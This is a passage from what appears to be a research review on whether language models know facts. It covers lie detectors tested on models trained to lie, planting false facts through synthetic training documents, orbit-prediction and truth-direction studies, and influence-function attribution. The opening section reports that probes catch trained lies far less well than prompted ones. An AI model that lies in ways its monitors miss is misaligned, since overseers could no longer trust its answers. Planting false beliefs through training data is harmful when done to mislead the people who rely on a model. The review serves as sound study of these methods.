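The researchers tested four lie detectors on these models. The three that use hidden states or token probabilities did much worse here than on lies that a prompt had asked for. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

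| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed-instructions probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy for all three. Some of the drop in balanced accuracy therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations, rather than from how the detectors ranked the answers.

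The fourth detector, another model that read the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected training responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage. Cooney and colleagues call the problem circular, because showing that a model has a hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection. Such a study can include only beliefs that some existing method can find, so its results may overstate the accuracy of methods similar to the one used for selection.

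### How deeply models believe planted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league, and others were absurd, such as a law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. For each fact, they had a model write varied documents, including news articles and textbooks, as if from a world where it was true. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the fact in the prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

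They measured the depth of a belief in three ways. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that figure when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. It should keep the belief when someone argues against it. And its hidden states for the claim should resemble those for ordinary true statements.

Training on documents often succeeded on all three measures. Stating the fact in the prompt affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Editing the weights rarely affected related tasks. The absurd facts were fragile even after training on documents. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

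In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, the length of the model's reasoning had almost no relation to how often it gave the planted answer. In one case the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

An ordinary truth probe also classified most of the planted claims as true and the original facts as false, except for the most absurd claims. To give probes a better chance of finding a difference, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the other. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

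Even where a probe succeeded, the model may not have doubted the claim. The documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this difference.

The failures matter more for the question of knowledge. If a probe scores a plausible falsehood from fabricated documents the same as an ordinary fact, a high score on a true statement is weak evidence that the model learned it from accurate documents. The cake experiment also shows that the model's answer follows its training text, since the researchers changed the text while the best baking temperature stayed the same. The usual answer of 350°F still isn't lucky. Cookbooks give that temperature because it works, and they would presumably give 450°F if cakes needed it.

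### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

In a small artificial world, researchers know the law that produced the training data as well as the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict where the planets would go next with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The simulation used Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

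F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To test whether the model had learned this law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces. A model that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to predict the forces elsewhere. In a test on our own solar system, they gave it the forces at 1 percent of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it further on a larger set of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

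They found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves usually predicted legal ones. When the researchers trained a model further to draw the board, it often drew one with pieces in the wrong places but exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The model had learned only "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure with orbits partly to how the earlier model received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random vector, so the model started training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, on simpler simulated orbits, and varied how many past positions the model could see. They then used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions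 of the elliptical orbit. The table gives the best R² for each.

| Past positions visible | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given two positions apparently calculated the force, as Newton would have, while the model given 100 seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler would have. Models given more positions also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

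A model that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses doesn't represent what causes them, but its correct predictions aren't lucky. Every planet in this simulation moves in an ellipse, so the method would work for any other planet in it. In that respect it is safer than naming the most mentioned city. It would fail if a second star passed close by, but whether that counts as a nearby case depends on the model's intended use. An R² above 0.9999 is therefore good evidence that a model can predict orbits of the kind tested, but not that it knows why planets move as they do.

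### How a truth direction can arise

Language models learn to predict text, so it isn't obvious why they should represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. If so, a model that recognizes a false statement can better predict what comes next. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat.

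They built an artificial world to test this. Each training example pairs two subjects with attributes, such as the capital of France with "Paris" and Churchill's nationality with "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that can tell which kind of example it is reading reduces its average loss on the final word by

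H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

This is 1 bit if half of the examples are correct, but only 0.08 bits if 99 percent are.

Even 0.08 bits was enough for a one-layer model. Within about 1,000 training batches, it had memorized the correct attributes and predicted them even in false examples. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first was false.

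The model does this by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has stored for that subject. The vectors for the two attributes largely cancel if they match and leave a longer vector if they don't. A later step rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

In this world, "true" just means "what the training text usually says". If most texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would put that claim on the true side. This would explain why ordinary truth probes accept planted falsehoods. Such a direction also couldn't distinguish between a fact learned from good sources and one the training text got right by chance.

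The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of annotated news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events labelled "certainly false" appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But in this kind of annotation, that label normally means that the article presents the event as not having happened. An accurate report that nobody was injured would therefore contain a "false" event, so the figures don't show that errors or lies cluster.

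A more relevant experiment used Llama 3 8B, which gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. When the researchers shifted the model's hidden states in the direction from false to true, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences. Llama therefore seems to use something along this direction, though the direction may have arisen through a different mechanism than in the small model.

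### A true sentence in a mostly false source

A hypothetical website makes 100 claims about the history of a small town. The writer invented 99 of them, but the claim that the mill burned down in 1871 is true. No other text mentions the fire. A model trained on the site correctly says that the mill burned down in 1871.

Whether the model meets the causal condition depends on how the true sentence got onto the website. If the writer copied it from an old chronicle, the fire is among the causes of the model's answer. If the writer made up a fire and happened to choose the right building and year, the real fire is not among them. The website and the model would be identical in both cases, so someone would have to investigate the writer to tell which had happened.

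Even if the writer copied the sentence, the model's method may be poor. A model that accepts everything on the site will be wrong about 99 claims in 100, and a tester can find this out by asking about the other claims. If the model rejects the 99 invented claims and accepts only the one about the fire, it may have had some basis for doing so, such as other texts that contradict the invented claims. Its belief about the fire would then have better support.

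Slocum and colleagues cite earlier findings that when training texts conflict, models favour claims that appear more often or come from sources that look trustworthy. Neither tendency would help here if the site looks like a town archive and nothing contradicts it. The mechanism Ravfogel and colleagues describe might lead a model to doubt everything on the site, including the fire. But their experiment with Llama tested how false sentences in a prompt affect the next answer, not how a false source affects what a model learns in training.

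A planted-fact experiment could test this. Researchers would train one model on the site with 99 claims that contradict well-known facts, and another on a version with 99 accurate claims, keeping the sentence about the mill the same in both. If the first model held the belief about the fire less firmly, then the accuracy of the claims that appear alongside a sentence in training affects whether a model accepts it.

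### Tracing an answer to its sources

Researchers who didn't train a model themselves would have to trace its answer back to the texts behind it. According to *NanoKnow* (2026), identifying where in its training data a model learned a fact "remains an open research question". Deleting texts and retraining the model is the most direct method, but nobody can retrain a large model once for every text.

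Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training text z and a question with its answer q,

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's loss on a text, ∇L lists how that loss changes with each of the model's weights, and H describes how the average loss curves around the final weights. The simplest version leaves out H and checks whether training on the two texts would change the weights in similar directions. If ∇L(q) is (2, 1), a text with ∇L = (3, 0) has an influence of 6, and a text with ∇L = (−1, 2) has an influence of 0.

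Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates by retraining models. They trained one model with the texts containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern and another without them, and confirmed that only the first had learned it. They then tested whether influence functions picked out those texts. With small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, the highest-ranked texts were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or pattern.

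The results that Sindlinger and colleagues cite for larger models are also mixed. In one study, texts supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. In another, a standard keyword search was better than an influence method at finding texts that state a fact.

These results don't necessarily mean the estimates are wrong, because a text can influence an answer without stating the fact. If a model says that Paris is the capital of France because texts often mention the two together, football reports may be among the real causes. An accurate tool would then rank those reports highly, and its failure to find texts about the French government would be evidence that the model was right by accident. It is hard to tell this from an error by the tool, but retraining the model without those reports helps.

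Influence functions have another weakness when many texts support the same answer. If 20 articles say that Paris is the capital, each may appear to have no influence because the other 19 would be enough without it. Researchers can avoid this by removing whole groups of texts. Sindlinger and colleagues describe studies in which removing or disguising the relevant names made models less likely to learn a fact. But models also gave some correct answers when no text in their training data mentioned the two names together. The researchers attributed this to common answers and to inference from related facts. If a model's answer is right only because it is a common one, the model is plausibly right by luck.

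Other tools look for texts that support an answer, whether or not they caused it. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things and trained nine models on them. They also wrote misleading versions that kept the topic and style but removed or changed the facts needed for an answer. Averaged over five ways of asking, the best ordinary search method placed a correct source among its top ten results 37.3 percent of the time. A ranking system trained for the task reached 52.2 percent. Its top ten therefore lacked a correct source almost half the time, even though the collection was small and known to contain the answer.

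*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive value of tracing sources is explanation. For the causal condition, though, even a perfect tool would explain only how the training text led to the model's answer. It could identify the website about the mill, but it couldn't show whether the website's writer had read the chronicle.

### A proposal: building a Gettier case on purpose

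No published experiment appears to have deliberately built a Gettier case in a language model. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) discusses Gettier's cases and AI, but only for systems that reason in formal logic. It grades knowledge from 1 (more likely than not) to 5 (certain), so Smith, the subject of Gettier's cases, can count as having knowledge of some grade. The following proposal for language models uses the document method of Slocum and colleagues.

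1. Choose 500 real but obscure people born in 50 cities, with five cities in each of ten countries. Exclude anyone whose country of birth the model can already guess, for example from the name.
2. For each person, draw a false birthplace by lot from the other 49 cities.
3. Write varied, convincing documents that give the false city but don't mention or hint at the country, and train a model on them. This is the misled model.
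4. Train another copy on the same documents with the true cities. This is the informed model.

Both models can already name the country each city is in. For each person, four of the 49 possible false cities are in the right country, so the random draw should produce about 500 × 4/49, or 41, Gettier cases. If a woman was born in Graz and the draw assigns her Linz, the misled model should conclude that she was born in Austria, which is true, from the false premise that she was born in Linz. For the other 459 or so people, it should name the wrong country, which would show that its answers follow the planted cities.

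Because the false city was drawn by lot, it is in the right country only by chance. If a clerk had instead confused two Austrian cities, the record would still have been a fairly good guide to the country, and someone who relied on it might know that Berg was born in Austria.

Researchers could then run each kind of test on the conclusion that Berg was born in Austria.

| Test of the misled model | Expected result | What a different result would mean |
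|---|---|---|
| Ask for her country of birth | "Austria", the same as the informed model | The model hasn't combined the planted city with what it knows about geography, so there is no Gettier case to test. |
| Read its written reasoning | It mentions Linz, which is a false step | If it mentions no city, it may have stored the country directly or left out the step. |
| Ask which Austrian state she was born in | "Upper Austria", although Graz is in Styria | If it says "Styria", it probably has another source of information about her. |
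| Apply a truth probe to "Berg was born in Austria" | About the same score as in the informed model | The probe may be reading some difference left by the training documents. |
| Replace the hidden state for Linz with one for Lyon | The answer changes to "France" | The answer may not depend on the false city, or the researchers may have changed the wrong hidden state. |
| Trace the answer to its sources | Documents that place her in Linz rank highest | The answer may come from something else, or the tool may have failed. |

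If the results are as expected, a tester who sees only the 41 lucky cases will give the misled model full marks on countries. On all 500 people, the model would get about 8 percent right, which is slightly worse than picking one of the ten countries at random.

The probe result would be the most informative. There is no obvious reason why a false belief that Berg was born in Linz should look different inside a model from a true one, and Slocum and colleagues' probes did not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods they planted from true beliefs. The belief is false because Berg was born in Graz, and this fact has left no trace in the misled model. If a probe could still separate the two models' conclusions about Austria, researchers should first suspect that it had detected some difference between the cities or the documents. They could check this by drawing the cities again and training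 new models.

Unlike the probe, the tests of reasoning, related questions and interventions can show that the conclusion depends on the premise that Berg was born in Linz. Someone would still have to look up where Berg was born to find out that this premise is false.
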